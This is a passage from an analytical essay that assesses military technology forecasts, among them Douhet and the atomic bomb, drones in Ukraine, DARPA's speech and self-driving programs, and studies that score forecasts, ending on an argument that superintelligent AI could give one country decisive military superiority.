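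Enemy adaptation also did more harm to the failed forecasts than to the successful ones. Germany could jam British radar or fly beneath it, and the Allies blinded German radar over Hamburg in 1943 with strips of metal foil. Both sides kept using radar, and these countermeasures didn't disprove the forecasts about it, because nobody had claimed that it would win before the enemy could respond. The forecasts of a knockout blow and a lock-out both depended on speed, so they failed if an opponent survived the first weeks and learned from them.

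## Were the forecasts wrong, or only early?

Believers in military revolutions can accept all these failures and reply that the forecasters were wrong only about the timing. A single aircraft destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945, drones now cause most casualties in Ukraine, and driverless taxis carry paying passengers in American cities.

If the three forecasts were only early, the record is a reason to distrust predicted dates, but not to doubt that the capability would be decisive once it came.

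### One bomb over Hiroshima

In British cities a ton of high explosive killed four or five people. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that the single bomb that a B-29 dropped on Hiroshima killed 60,000 to 70,000, about as many civilians as German air attacks killed in Britain in the whole war. Matching it at the British rate would take:

65,000 ÷ 4.5 ≈ 14,400 tons

The Survey's own estimate was much lower. It calculated that 220 B-29s carrying 2,100 tons of bombs (1,200 incendiary, 400 high explosive and 500 fragmentation) could have caused the same damage and casualties at Hiroshima. For Nagasaki it gave 125 B-29s and 1,200 tons. Japanese houses were mostly wooden and burned easily, and the people of Hiroshima were out of their shelters because the authorities had sounded the all-clear when they saw how few aircraft were coming.

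American fire raids had already killed people on the scale of the atomic bombings. On the night of 9 March 1945, about 280 B-29s burned much of Tokyo and, by most estimates, killed at least 80,000 people. The atomic bomb was new because one aircraft could now cause destruction that had previously required a fleet.

The atomic bomb crossed a real threshold. The Hiroshima bomb released about as much energy as 15,000 tons of TNT, while the largest conventional bomb of the war, the RAF's Grand Slam, held about four tons of explosive. No series of improvements led from one to the other. Nuclear fission releases millions of times as much energy per kilogram as a chemical explosive, but the chain reaction sustains itself only when there is at least a critical mass of fissile material.

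The damage grew by less than the energy. The distance at which a blast knocks down a house grows roughly with the cube root of the energy, so the area it flattens grows with the two-thirds power:

15,000^(2/3) ≈ 600

One 15,000-ton explosion therefore flattens about as much ground as 600 one-ton charges whose blasts never overlap. Sixty B-29s could carry those charges at ten tons each. Real bombs were about half steel, and many missed or fell on ground already wrecked, so the Survey's figure of 220 aircraft is reasonable.

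The bomber had hardly changed, so the threshold lay in the bomb. The B-29 over Hiroshima was a modified version of the type that had been burning Japanese cities since March, and it was not much harder to shoot down. The Survey doubted that such bombers could operate for long beyond the range of protective fighters. But far fewer of them now had to reach their targets. Suppose defenders shoot down 90 of 100 bombers, a far worse loss rate than the Americans suffered at Schweinfurt. With ordinary bombs, the ten survivors drop about 100 tons and kill perhaps 450 people at the British rate. With atomic bombs, they can destroy ten cities. Airmen were finally right about what followed from Baldwin's claim that the bomber will always get through.

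The Survey estimated that, given control of the air and enough bombs, the atomic bomb multiplied the destructive power of a single bomber by 50 to 250. With enough bombs, it thought, the B-29s in the Pacific could have destroyed every Japanese city of more than 30,000 people in one day. But the United States had used both bombs it had ready, and it owned only nine in mid-1946, according to stockpile figures the government later released.

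The atomic bombs of 1945 also had limits. The big plants on the edge of Hiroshima made about three-quarters of the city's industrial output, and the Survey thought they could have resumed nearly normal production within 30 days. At Nagasaki, people well inside tunnels survived even when they were almost directly under the explosion. Hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles removed most of these limits over the next fifteen years or so.

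### Douhet and the surrender of Japan

The case for Douhet is that he described nuclear war before anyone could wage it. Overy (1992), in *Air Power and the Origins of Deterrence Theory before 1939*, argues that the theory had been ahead of the technology and that the two matched again after 1945. He also warns against exaggerating how much changed in 1945. Nuclear strategists argued about whether to strike first or retaliate, and whether to target cities or forces, as airmen had in the 1930s. Some people took part in both debates. Air forces had also wanted a much more powerful bomb since the First World War.

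Douhet expected bombers to win wars with explosives, incendiaries and gas, and he published his theory seventeen years before scientists discovered fission. His followers made the same claim about the aircraft they had. In 1938, according to Overy, the head of Bomber Command asserted that 300 medium bombers could paralyse the Ruhr's heavy industry in two weeks with 1,500 sorties. The atomic bomb does not make that forecast correct. It did make part of Douhet's conclusion true, but this was closer to luck than foresight because he could not have known the reason.

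Whether it did what he expected depends on why Japan surrendered. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that Japan's leaders had been discussing ways to end the war since May 1945. The six members of the council that directed the war split evenly over the Allied terms, and none of them changed position after Hiroshima or the Soviet declaration of war three days later. The prime minister then used the fear of more atomic attacks to bring in the Emperor, who chose surrender. In the Survey's opinion, Japan would have surrendered before the end of 1945, and probably before November, even without the bombs, the Soviet attack or any planned invasion.

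Later historians have challenged the Survey's claim. Barton Bernstein argued in 1995 that its own interviews did not support such confidence. Richard Frank, in *Downfall* (1999), held that Japan's leaders were not close to surrendering on terms the Allies would accept before Hiroshima. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, in *Racing the Enemy* (2005), gave more weight to the Soviet attack, which ended Japan's hope that Moscow would mediate. Frank's reading gives Douhet his best support, much more than Hasegawa's does.

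None of them describes the process Douhet predicted, in which bombed civilians force their rulers to make peace. The Survey judged that Japan's leaders treated public opinion as only one factor and "in no sense as controlling". It also thought most Japanese would have passively faced death if the Emperor had ordered them to fight on. By then Japan had lost most of its navy and merchant shipping in more than three years of war.

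Since 1945 nuclear powers have often failed to win wars against weaker opponents. The United States did not win in Korea or Vietnam, nor did the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Conventional bombing has not worked much better. The Americans dropped at least twice as many tons of bombs on Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia as the Allies had dropped in the Second World War, and North Vietnam still won. Serbia is the best counterexample, since it gave up Kosovo in 1999 after 78 days of NATO bombing. But Serbia also faced Kosovan guerrillas on the ground, a possible NATO invasion and the loss of Russian support.

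Russia has bombed Ukrainian cities since 2022. *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 3, 2026* (Bern, 2026) reports that Russia was intensifying its attacks on Kyiv and other cities, with three daytime strikes in a row. Ukraine was still fighting. Russia also has the world's largest nuclear arsenal, which has probably limited what Ukraine's allies were willing to do but has not made Ukraine give in.

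Nuclear weapons have proved more useful for preventing wars between their owners than for winning wars. Two countries that can each destroy the other are in the position Baldwin feared in 1932.

### Drones over Ukraine

The case that the network theorists were early is simpler, because much of what they wanted now exists. Ukrainian units share a map called Delta, which combines reports from drones and other sensors. A drone operator can often find a target and attack it within minutes. Russia has its own version of this. On 2 December 2026 it used 8,836 attack drones, according to Ukrainian General Staff figures in UA.News' *The General Staff has released a map of combat operations in Ukraine* (2026).

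Ukraine's defence ministry said in late October that Ukrainian drones had killed or severely wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers since January (Kyiv Independent, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*, 2026). In September, drones accounted for 32,739 of the 46,230 Russian losses the General Staff claimed, or about 70 percent. Oleksiy Melnyk, a former Ukrainian defence official, had put the share at 70 to 80 percent in May (Kyiv Independent, *Russian losses to Ukrainian drones surge in early October, Madyar says*, 2026).

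Nobody outside the Ukrainian government can check these totals. The ministry says it has video of every hit, but units earn points for verified hits and exchange the points for more drones and equipment, so they have a reason to overcount. Drone hits may also be easier to credit than artillery hits, because drones film what they strike.

Other evidence makes the scale of Russian losses believable. Mediazona's *Leaked Rosstat data reveals 500,000 Russian war dead* (2026) uses death records that hackers obtained from Russia's statistics agency. It counts at least 490,000 registered military deaths by the end of September and estimates about 700,000 with the missing included. The Kremlin rejects these findings. Ukraine publishes no full count of its own losses, but Outlook India's *The Human Cost Of Putin's Invasion* (2026) cites a July estimate by the Center for Strategic and International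 Studies of 525,000 to 625,000 Ukrainian military casualties, including 125,000 to 150,000 dead.

All this has produced a very slow war. Hindustan Times' *Ten Months of War to Gain 46 Square Miles* (2026) reports a calculation by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, that Russia gained 46 square miles (about 120 square kilometres) from January to October 2026, against 1,874 square miles in the whole of 2025. In November it gained just under 20 square kilometres, according to Arab News' *Russian gains in Ukraine restricted in November*. If the General Staff's claim of 68,104 Russian losses that month is right, Russia lost about 3,400 men for each square kilometre. A Russian push for the town of Dobropillia had also failed to break through by early December, according to Meduza's *Moscow and Kyiv enter winter locked in a fierce new battle* (2026).

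The war in Ukraine has produced nearly the opposite of the lock-out that Cebrowski and Garstka predicted. Both armies have sensors and cheap precise weapons, and neither can gather a large force near the front without the other seeing and attacking it. Drones make movement deadly in a belt about 20 kilometres deep.

### Evolution or revolution?

Stephen Biddle, who had attributed the outcome of the Gulf War to a gap in skill, applied a similar argument to Ukraine in *Back in the Trenches* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2023). He compared losses in Ukraine with those of the world wars and did not find them unprecedented. Results had also varied widely while the weapons stayed much the same. Ukraine's army broke through thinly held Russian lines near Kharkiv in September 2022, then failed against deep, well-prepared ones in the summer of 2023. Biddle concluded that soldiers were adapting to new weapons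 by old means, such as digging in, spreading out and using cover, and that the change was evolutionary.

Others see a revolution. T. X. Hammes, who had mocked the mathematics of network-centric warfare in 1998, argued in *Game-changers* (2023) that constant surveillance and cheap precise weapons were shifting the advantage on land to the defender. General Mark Milley, formerly the most senior American officer, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2024 that drones and AI were changing war and that American forces were not ready.

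Biddle wrote before drones caused most of the casualties, and some later events are evidence against his view. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War attributes Russia's poor year mainly to Ukraine's new mid-range drones. In 2025 Russian trucks could drive to within about 20 miles of the front with little risk of attack, but in 2026 drones hit them along those roads and cut off ammunition and men. DARPA planned something similar with Assault Breaker in 1978, though for use against columns of tanks.

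But in September 2026 the Ukrainians attacked near Lyman after weeks of preparation. Drones first cut Russian supplies, and then other units struck the Russian drone pilots as infantry and armour moved forward. The operation's commander claimed to have taken 107 square miles by mid-October. Barros said the operation proved that heavy vehicles could move again if an army first created the right conditions, which is almost exactly Biddle's argument. But the attack used one of Ukraine's best corps, with ample resources, so other units may not be able to repeat it.

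Small groups of men on foot also still get past the drones. Russian soldiers had already infiltrated about 36 percent of the ground that Russia captured in November, according to Факти ICTV's *Скільки території окупувала Росія у листопаді 2026 року* (2026). Commanders see far more than they did in 1998, but they still lack the clear view of the whole battlefield that Owens forecast.

Extra drones have not brought a sudden jump in effect either. Mediafax's *Bilanțul Kievului după atacurile cu drone din 2026* (2026) reports that Ukraine's procurement agency contracted for 300 percent more drones in 2026 than in 2025. Yet the monthly toll that Kyiv claims for them stayed between about 26,000 and 34,000 from January to September. This is weak evidence because drones are delivered some time after they are contracted, but it does not look like a threshold.

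Drones could still help decide the war by wearing Russia down. A NATO official put Russian losses in 2026 at 455,000 against about 415,000 recruits, according to Lidovky.cz's *Bezprecedentní krveprolití* (2026). But victory would then come by attrition, in the fifth year of fighting or later, and the network theorists had promised to make attrition unnecessary.

Both readings can be partly right. Drones may pass Hundley's test for a revolution, because the fast armoured breakthrough, a core skill of the leading armies, has at least become much harder. They may also have prolonged the war, as machine guns did in the First World War.

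### Speech and driverless cars after 1993

Of these forecasts, DARPA's from 1983 was most plausibly early rather than wrong. Computers now do much of what its planners described, but with methods they did not expect.

Speech recognition met the program's numerical targets on time but took another decade or two to come into common use. In 1997 James Baker's company, Dragon Systems, began selling software that took continuous dictation on a personal computer. It relied on the statistical methods he had applied to speech recognition in the 1970s. In 2011 Microsoft researchers used a deep neural network, a program that learns from examples through many layers of simple calculations, to identify the sounds in a recording. This cut the share of words transcribed wrongly in a standard set of telephone conversations from 27.4 to 18.5 percent. In 2016 another Microsoft team reported an error rate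 of 5.9 percent, about the same as that of professional transcribers. None of these systems used rules of English written by experts.

Driving took longer. In 1987 DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle reached 5 km/h across open country and finished about 75 percent of its test runs (Brachman, Gunning and Burke, *DARPA's Impact on AI*, 2020). In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon vehicle steered itself for 98 percent of a drive from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while a person worked the accelerator and brake.

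DARPA tried again with prize contests. In March 2004 it offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive 142 miles through the Mojave Desert, and none of the 15 finalists got further than nine miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, more than four times the distance set in the 1983 plan. Stanford University's car, Stanley, won at an average of about 19 miles an hour. In 2007 six teams finished a course with traffic.

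Stanley learned from examples, which addressed the problem that had defeated the earlier vehicle. Its lasers could measure the ground accurately only for about 20 metres ahead, too short a distance for high speed. Its camera saw further but could not tell a shadow from a ditch. The software learned how the ground that the lasers had found safe looked to the camera, then searched the rest of the image for ground that looked the same. It repeated this as the light and the road changed, so nobody had to write a rule for each condition. Stanley did have one advantage over the vehicle of the 1980s, which was that DARPA gave the teams the route as a list of GPS coordinates.

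Google hired Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, and started the project that became Waymo. Waymo opened driverless taxis to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by 2025 it reported more than 250,000 paid rides a week in several American cities. Brachman and colleagues credit DARPA's contests for all of this, and Thrun agrees, but Brachman and colleagues are not neutral because their article describes their own work at the agency. In 1995 a German team under Ernst Dickmanns had already driven a Mercedes from Munich to Denmark and back, mostly under computer control, without DARPA's money.

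The military uses lagged behind the civilian ones. The Army's robot scout never arrived as a ground vehicle, and flying drones now do the scouting, usually with a person at the controls. In the 1990s DARPA tried again to help commanders, with a system called Command Post of the Future. DARPA planned modules for reasoning and speech, but the Army adopted the system mainly as a shared display. The Pilot's Associate had failed to recognise enemy manoeuvres, but in a DARPA contest in 2020, a program that had learned by trial and error beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five of their simulated dogfights. However, the simulator gave the program the opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft would have to determine for itself.

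The planners of 1983 were right about computing power, but a commander who had bet on their forecast would have bought expert systems.

### How late is too late?

The table gives two delays for each case, one from the date of the forecast and one from the date by which the forecasters expected it to come true. Douhet set no year, so his second delay starts in 1939, when the next great war began. DARPA expected results in about ten years, or 1993, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff expected the networked force by 2010.

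| Forecast | What arrived | Years after the forecast | Years after the expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing ends a war quickly (1921) | Atomic bomb, 1945 | 24 | 6 |
| Computers understand speech (1983) | Dictation software for ordinary offices, 1997 | 14 | 4 |
| A vehicle drives itself across country (1983) | Stanley, 2005 | 22 | 12 |
| Completely autonomous vehicles (1983) | Driverless taxis open to the public, 2020 | 37 | 27 |
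| A networked force wins by speed (1998) | Drones and shared maps in mass use, about 2023, without the quick victory | 25 | 13 |

These dates depend partly on what counts as fulfilling a forecast. Counting hydrogen bombs on missiles as the true fulfilment of Douhet's idea would add about fifteen years to the first row.

The usefulness of a forecast that comes true late depends on what people did because of it. In September 1938 the British Cabinet had to decide within days whether to risk war over Czechoslovakia, and for that decision the forecast of a knockout blow was false, even though such a blow became possible in 1945. The Army's designers were in a similar position in 1999, because they gave up armour for information that did not exist yet.

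Tank buyers plan further ahead. The American M1 entered service in 1980 and the Army still uses it, so a warning in 1998 that cheap flying weapons would one day attack tanks would have been useful even 25 years early. Being early can also work for research managers, and DARPA's money helped sustain the statistical work on speech.

Whether early preparations fit also depends on whether the technology came the way the forecasters said it would. Air planners who believed in bombing had pressed for long-range aircraft, and without the B-29 the United States would have had trouble delivering the atomic bomb in 1945. That preparation fitted, partly by luck, but gas masks and a million burial forms did not. Expert systems did not lead to the self-driving car Stanley. A force that expected to win quickly was badly prepared for years of trench warfare under drones.

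## How often do forecasts of military technology fail?

Historians remember the predicted knockout blow from strategic bombing, Strategic Computing and network-centric warfare partly because they failed. Three cases chosen in that way cannot show how often such forecasts come true, which is their base rate. Calculating that requires the total number of comparable forecasts as well as the number that failed. Three failures in four forecasts would be a terrible record, but three in three hundred would be an excellent one.

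Arguments about forecasting often rely on selected examples. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, notes that writers who think long-range forecasting works list forecasts that look prescient, while those who think it is hopeless list embarrassing ones. He worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that wanted to know how far it could rely on forecasts of ten years or more. He looked for large collections of scored forecasts and found only a few, all with serious faults.

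A fair sample would start with forecasts that someone had collected without regard to how they turned out. Each forecast would also need several things that old forecasts usually lack:

- A claim precise enough to judge. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000, and the true figure was about 370. A 1964 forecast promised "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and nobody can say whether they came.
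- A date.
- A probability. A forecaster who is right half the time has done well if he claimed 50 percent confidence and badly if he claimed 90.
- A baseline, such as a simple extension of the existing trend, because anyone can score well by predicting the obvious.
- A judge with nothing at stake.

The sample would also have to count the technologies that arrived without anyone forecasting them.

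Douhet gave no date for his short war, and Cebrowski and Garstka gave no date either. Of the three forecasts, only DARPA's had the dates and numbers needed for a sample that researchers can score. The forecasts in such samples are mostly about whether a device will exist, rather than whether it will win wars, which is the kind of claim that matters here.

### O'Hanlon's 29 technologies

Michael O'Hanlon, who doubted the claims made for networked forces in the 1990s, is one of the few defence analysts to have published a long list of forecasts and later graded their accuracy himself. Believers in a military revolution often cited Moore's law, that computing power doubles about every two years, and argued that other technologies were starting to advance as fast. For a book in 2000, O'Hanlon assessed 29 technologies one at a time, starting with the physics, then reading the research literature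 and consulting experts, some of them at American weapons laboratories. Some enthusiasts expected new sensors to make the oceans transparent, but light and radar cannot penetrate more than a couple of hundred metres of water.

O'Hanlon rated how far each technology would advance by 2020. "Moderate" meant an improvement of at most a few tens of percent, "high" meant roughly 50 to 100 percent, and "revolutionary" meant that forces could do important things that had been impossible before. In *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* (2018), he revised the ratings to match what had happened.

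| Rating in 2000 | Technologies | Revised rating in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary | Computer hardware; computer software | Unchanged |
| High | Robotics | Revolutionary |
| High | Chemical sensors; biological sensors; radio communications; laser communications; radio-frequency weapons; nonlethal weapons; biological weapons | Moderate |
| Moderate | Radar and radio sensors; missiles | High |
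| Moderate | Optical, infrared and ultraviolet sensors; sonar and motion sensors; magnetic detection; particle beams as sensors; explosives; fuels; jet engines; internal-combustion engines; rockets; ships; armour; stealth; other weapons of mass destruction; particle beams as weapons; electric guns; lasers; long-range kinetic energy weapons | Unchanged |

He left 19 ratings alone, lowered seven and raised three. "At the risk of provoking hecklers", he gave himself an A-minus.

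None of O'Hanlon's eight "high" ratings held. A forecaster who had rated all 29 technologies "moderate" would have matched 24 of the revised ratings, five more than O'Hanlon did. But that forecaster would have missed computers, which O'Hanlon got right and which mattered more than most of the rest of the list together. Counting correct ratings is therefore a poor way to judge a forecaster, because it gives a technology such as jet fuel the same weight as software.

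O'Hanlon also graded his own forecasts, on a scale he calls subjective, but he had no obvious reason to grade them harshly. He wrote the book to argue that no broad revolution was under way, and he still expected too much of seven of the eight technologies he had picked out as promising.

His underestimates were worse. He had expected robotics to advance quickly, but not to change what forces could do. He also failed to foresee how vulnerable forces would become by relying on computers, and he thinks this vulnerability may be the most consequential development of the period. In 2017 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found virtually no major American weapon system whose defences against hacking it was confident in.

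O'Hanlon attributes both mistakes to examining technologies one at a time. Drones came from cheap processors, small components and years of testing in real wars, and the vulnerability to hacking came from putting computers into everything. He concludes that combinations are much harder to predict than components, especially when a large organisation has to do the combining. DARPA's pyramid and Cebrowski's three grids were both forecasts about combinations.

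His method was easiest to apply to technology that changes slowly. Many major weapons take about 20 years to develop, so the American fighter, submarine and aircraft carrier of 2020 were already in development in 2000. As late as 2018 he described the changes in drones and small satellites as important but confined to niches, though drones have since spread far beyond a niche in the war in Ukraine.

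### "The RMA may be back"

O'Hanlon then repeated the exercise in *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040*, keeping the 29 categories and adding ten, among them artificial intelligence, quantum computing, offensive cyber operations and 3D printing. He had argued against a revolution in military affairs (RMA) in the 1990s, but now wrote that "the RMA may be back. And the revolution may really happen this time."

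He expected computers and robotics to keep changing fast, with breakthroughs in AI and the use of big data. Lasers, hypersonic missiles, reusable rockets, unmanned submarines, biological pathogens and several other technologies might also advance very quickly. His reasons were partly political, since China and Russia could now compete with the West in military innovation, and rivalry rewards armed forces that innovate.

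O'Hanlon's forecast deserves more attention than an enthusiast's because he was a sceptic who changed his mind. But it will be hard to score in 2040, because he wrote that the sum of these changes "may or may not add up to a revolution" and gave no probability. He also thought rail guns, which fire shells by electromagnetic force, might soon replace ordinary guns on some major warships. That already looks doubtful, since the US Navy halted its rail gun program in 2021.

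### Eighty-one statements about 2020

A larger sample gives a more encouraging result. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, searched for works published between 1990 and 2000 that described warfare in 2020. They kept five: a magazine article, a think-tank report, O'Hanlon's book, the findings of the Army's study Army After Next, and *The War in 2020*, a novel by the intelligence officer Ralph Peters. From these they extracted 81 statements about ground warfare technology, such as "A mortar round will be precision guided".

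Ten senior Army scientists judged the statements, each scoring only those in fields they knew. A statement counted as true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had a finished system that had passed its tests, or if the technology was on sale or in use, even experimentally. The judges could give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76. Sixty-six of the 81 statements (81 percent) scored at least one half. By the loosest measure, 72 statements (89 percent) had pointed to a field where researchers had made progress and were still working.

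This loosest measure is too generous to be much use. Under it, DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle would have counted as a success in 1993, because researchers at Carnegie Mellon were still improving self-driving vehicles. The main test is also lenient. One statement was that an army would use a robotic ground vehicle as a scout, which was the Army's share of the 1983 plan. Seven of nine judges marked it entirely true, though flying drones do most of the scouting in the largest war of the 2020s.

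Some forecasts were already nearly true when they were written. Sweden's army had a precision-guided mortar round, the Strix, in the mid-1990s, and Soviet tanks could fire laser-guided missiles in the 1980s, before any of the five works appeared. The forecasters presumably had American weapons in mind, but any country's weapons counted under the scoring rule. Kott and Perconti offer no baseline, so we can't tell how well an informed person with no special insight would have scored.

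Accuracy varied a great deal between kinds of technology:

| Category | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons fired at targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons fired at visible targets | 0.50 |

The three information categories averaged 0.87 and the four physical ones 0.65. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 200 times under one way of counting correct forecasts, and about once in 30 times under a stricter one. An older study by Richard Albright found the same pattern in forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. Muehlhauser (2017) identifies these as the forecasts in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's book *The Year 2000*. About 80 percent of the computer and communications forecasts came true, compared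 with fewer than half of the others. Albright suggested that computing trends were already visible in 1967, so forecasters only had to extend them.

Network-centric warfare was a forecast about information technology, the kind forecasters predict best, and most of its equipment did arrive. Kott and Perconti deliberately left out whether a technology changed a war, because that depends on politics and on whether a war happens at all. Of the conditions in the chain, they scored whether the capability exists, gave some credit for fielding it, and did not test the two that involve the enemy.

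A forecaster can be right about a technology and wrong about its effect on warfare. Army After Next, the project led by General Robert Scales, was one of three sources that forecast swarms of armed drones destroying large numbers of ground targets, as has happened in Ukraine. But in July 1997 Scales also published an article whose subtitle called speed of manoeuvre "the essential ingredient of an information-age army", and the drones have made manoeuvre slow and deadly.

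The multiplication that weakens a chain of conditions applies here too. If a plan needs five technologies, each with an independent 0.76 chance of arriving, the chance of getting all five is:

0.76⁵ ≈ 0.25

The study has other limits. Kott was the chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory and Perconti its director, and they presented the result as support for spending on long-term research, which their laboratory does. Their judges were Army employees too. Kott and Perconti dropped the forecasters' caveats, so "X is possible if research goes well" became "X will be available". Thirty-three of the statements came wholly or partly from O'Hanlon's book, so the study is not independent of his scorecard. Kott and Perconti also did not count the technologies that all five sources missed, an omission they call perhaps a far more profound limitation than the rest.

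They also left out works that gave no date, including Krepinevich's 1992 assessment for the Office of Net Assessment. In the foreword to Krepinevich (2002), *The Military-Technical Revolution*, the office judged that the assessment had "held up well over time". That may be so, but nobody can check it against a deadline, and the office was judging work it had commissioned.

Other researchers asked different questions and got very different scores. Fye and colleagues found in 2013 that only 14 percent of technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 38 or 39 percent of shorter ones. They counted a forecast as a success only if the event missed the predicted year by no more than 30 percent of the forecast's length. A ten-year forecast made in 1983 would have had to come true between 1990 and 1996, so dictation software that went on sale in 1997 would have been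 a year too late. Much of the gap between 14 and 76 percent probably comes from whether the scorer counts timing.

Muehlhauser paid the team behind the 2013 study to do another one on long-range forecasts, and found its results hard to learn from as well. In 2023, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues published a better-designed study, which scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997, some of them for 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. This suggests that expertise helps with some long-range military questions, though the study tested predictions of governments' choices rather than of whether an invention would work.

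### Experts who said it could not be done

Experts have often underestimated new technology too. Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said in September 1933 that anyone who expected to get useful power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next morning.

The philosopher Toby Ord uses this story to show how wrong experts can be, but he adds in a footnote that Rutherford's confidence had irritated Szilard into looking for a way to release nuclear energy. Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, argues that this makes the error less surprising, since the invention was not simply about to appear anyway. A commenter on Aird's post replied that it makes matters worse, because Rutherford could hardly have expected his dismissal to set off the discovery. The commenter's argument is stronger.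 Rutherford knew as much about the nucleus as anyone alive, and he was right that the methods he knew used more energy than they released, but he could not rule out a method that nobody had thought of yet.

Enrico Fermi's case is milder. According to Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility" in early 1939. When a colleague asked what he meant, he said ten percent. That was a defensible estimate, even though "remote possibility" looks foolish as a dismissal, which is a good reason to ask forecasters for numbers.

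President Truman recalled in his memoirs that Admiral William Leahy, his chief of staff, told him in 1945 that the atomic bomb would never go off, and said he spoke as an expert in explosives. Leahy's expertise was in chemical explosives, which gave him no basis for judging whether a nuclear chain reaction would work.

Officers made similar mistakes about aircraft and tanks. Historians quote Admiral William Benson, then the US Navy's senior officer, as saying in 1919 that he could not conceive of any use the fleet would ever have for aviation. In 1939 the French general Narcisse Chauvineau argued, in a book on whether France could still be invaded, that tanks had been supposed to bring back short wars and had plainly failed. Marshal Pétain wrote the preface. Chauvineau's view fit the evidence from 1918, when tanks had not brought quick victory, but German tanks beat France the next year.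 Krepinevich notes in The National Interest that the French army barely changed its methods even after watching Germany overrun Poland, and that the leading navies went on discounting submarine warfare against trade after the First World War had shown what it could do.

These stories have the same selection problem as the failed forecasts. Aird observes that the famous underpredictions are a biased sample, because people retell the ones that went wrong. Engineers who doubted the nuclear-powered aircraft in the 1950s were right, but few people now quote them. O'Hanlon's list is small, but he drew it up before he knew the results. It had seven overestimates and three underestimates, or four if cyber vulnerability is included. This suggests that forecasts are more often too optimistic than too cautious, though excessive caution sometimes does more harm.

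### How many revolutions have there been?

Another approach is to ignore the forecasts and count the revolutions. Krepinevich's essay finds as many as ten since the fourteenth century:

1. Infantry, when archers and pikemen began to beat mounted knights
2. Artillery that could break castle walls
3. Sailing ships with heavy guns
4. Fortresses built to resist artillery
5. Muskets and the line tactics that suited them
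6. Napoleon's mass armies
7. Railways, telegraphs and rifled guns on land
8. Steam, steel and long-range guns at sea
9. Tanks, aircraft and radio between the world wars
10. Nuclear weapons

He was writing about 650 years after the first of them, so they came about once in 65 years. If revolutions arrive at random at a steady rate, the chance that at least one begins in any given 20 years is:

1 − e^(−20/65) ≈ 26 percent

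The rate has not been steady. Five of the ten revolutions fall in the two centuries before he wrote, or one every 40 years, which raises the chance to about 39 percent. These are the odds that some revolution will begin, so the odds that a particular technology will cause one are lower. O'Hanlon was following 29 technologies at once, most of which could not have caused a revolution.

Even this rough figure depends on who is counting. Krepinevich counts all the interwar changes as one revolution and nuclear weapons as another. O'Hanlon lists six transformations from the 1930s and 1940s alone: blitzkrieg, integrated air defence, carrier operations, amphibious assault, anti-submarine warfare and the atomic bomb. Hundley writes that technology has driven such revolutions "since the dawn of history", which would make them far more common.

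Historians who define military revolutions more strictly count fewer of them. According to Modern War Institute's *On the Precipice of a New Era of Warfare*, MacGregor Knox and Williamson Murray reserve the term "military revolution" for changes that recast whole societies and states. They call smaller changes, confined to the armed forces, "revolutions in military affairs". In a later paper for NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, Murray counts only five military revolutions. The fifth, in science, computing and communications, began towards the end of the Second World War and is still going on.

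The same forecast can count as a failure or a success depending on which list of military revolutions is used. Krepinevich, writing in 1994, listed no revolution after nuclear weapons, though he thought a new one was in its early stages, so by his list someone who announced in 1991 that it had arrived was wrong. By Murray's count, the world had already been in the middle of a revolution for more than 40 years, so the announcement was only late.

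Decisive advantages are rarer than revolutions on any of these counts. In at least four of Krepinevich's ten revolutions, the side that led early later lost the war or its lead. England had the longbow but lost the Hundred Years' War, partly because of French artillery. Napoleon's methods gave France an advantage for at least a decade, but he was beaten once other armies had learned them. France led the change to steam and iron at sea until Britain outbuilt it. Germany began the Second World War with the panzer division and lost.

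## What threshold arguments are made for military AI today?

O'Hanlon judged 29 military technologies one at a time. People who expect AI to decide wars can reply that it does not belong on such a list, because a capable enough AI would invent and improve the other technologies. The boldest threshold arguments for military AI make this claim. Other writers expect a large effect from much less advanced technology, such as cheap weapons that no longer need a pilot.

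### Superintelligence and the Gulf War

The best-known argument comes from Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay by a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI. He puts the threshold at superintelligence and gets from there to victory in five steps:

1. AI companies build AGI, for which he suggests 2027, with a question mark.
2. Copies of it take over AI research and produce superintelligence, perhaps in less than a year.
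3. By the end of the decade, billions of superhuman AI agents are at work.
4. They turn to weapons research and fit a century of military progress into less than ten years.
5. A country with a lead of one to three years can then defeat its rivals as easily as the American-led coalition defeated Iraq in 1991.

In "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner credits the Gulf War coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years over Iraq. He notes that the coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000.

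A century of progress in ten years is ten times the old pace. At that pace, a lead of two or three years would equal the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years, but a one-year lead would equal only ten. A one-year lead would match the coalition's only if progress ran at least 20 times the old pace.

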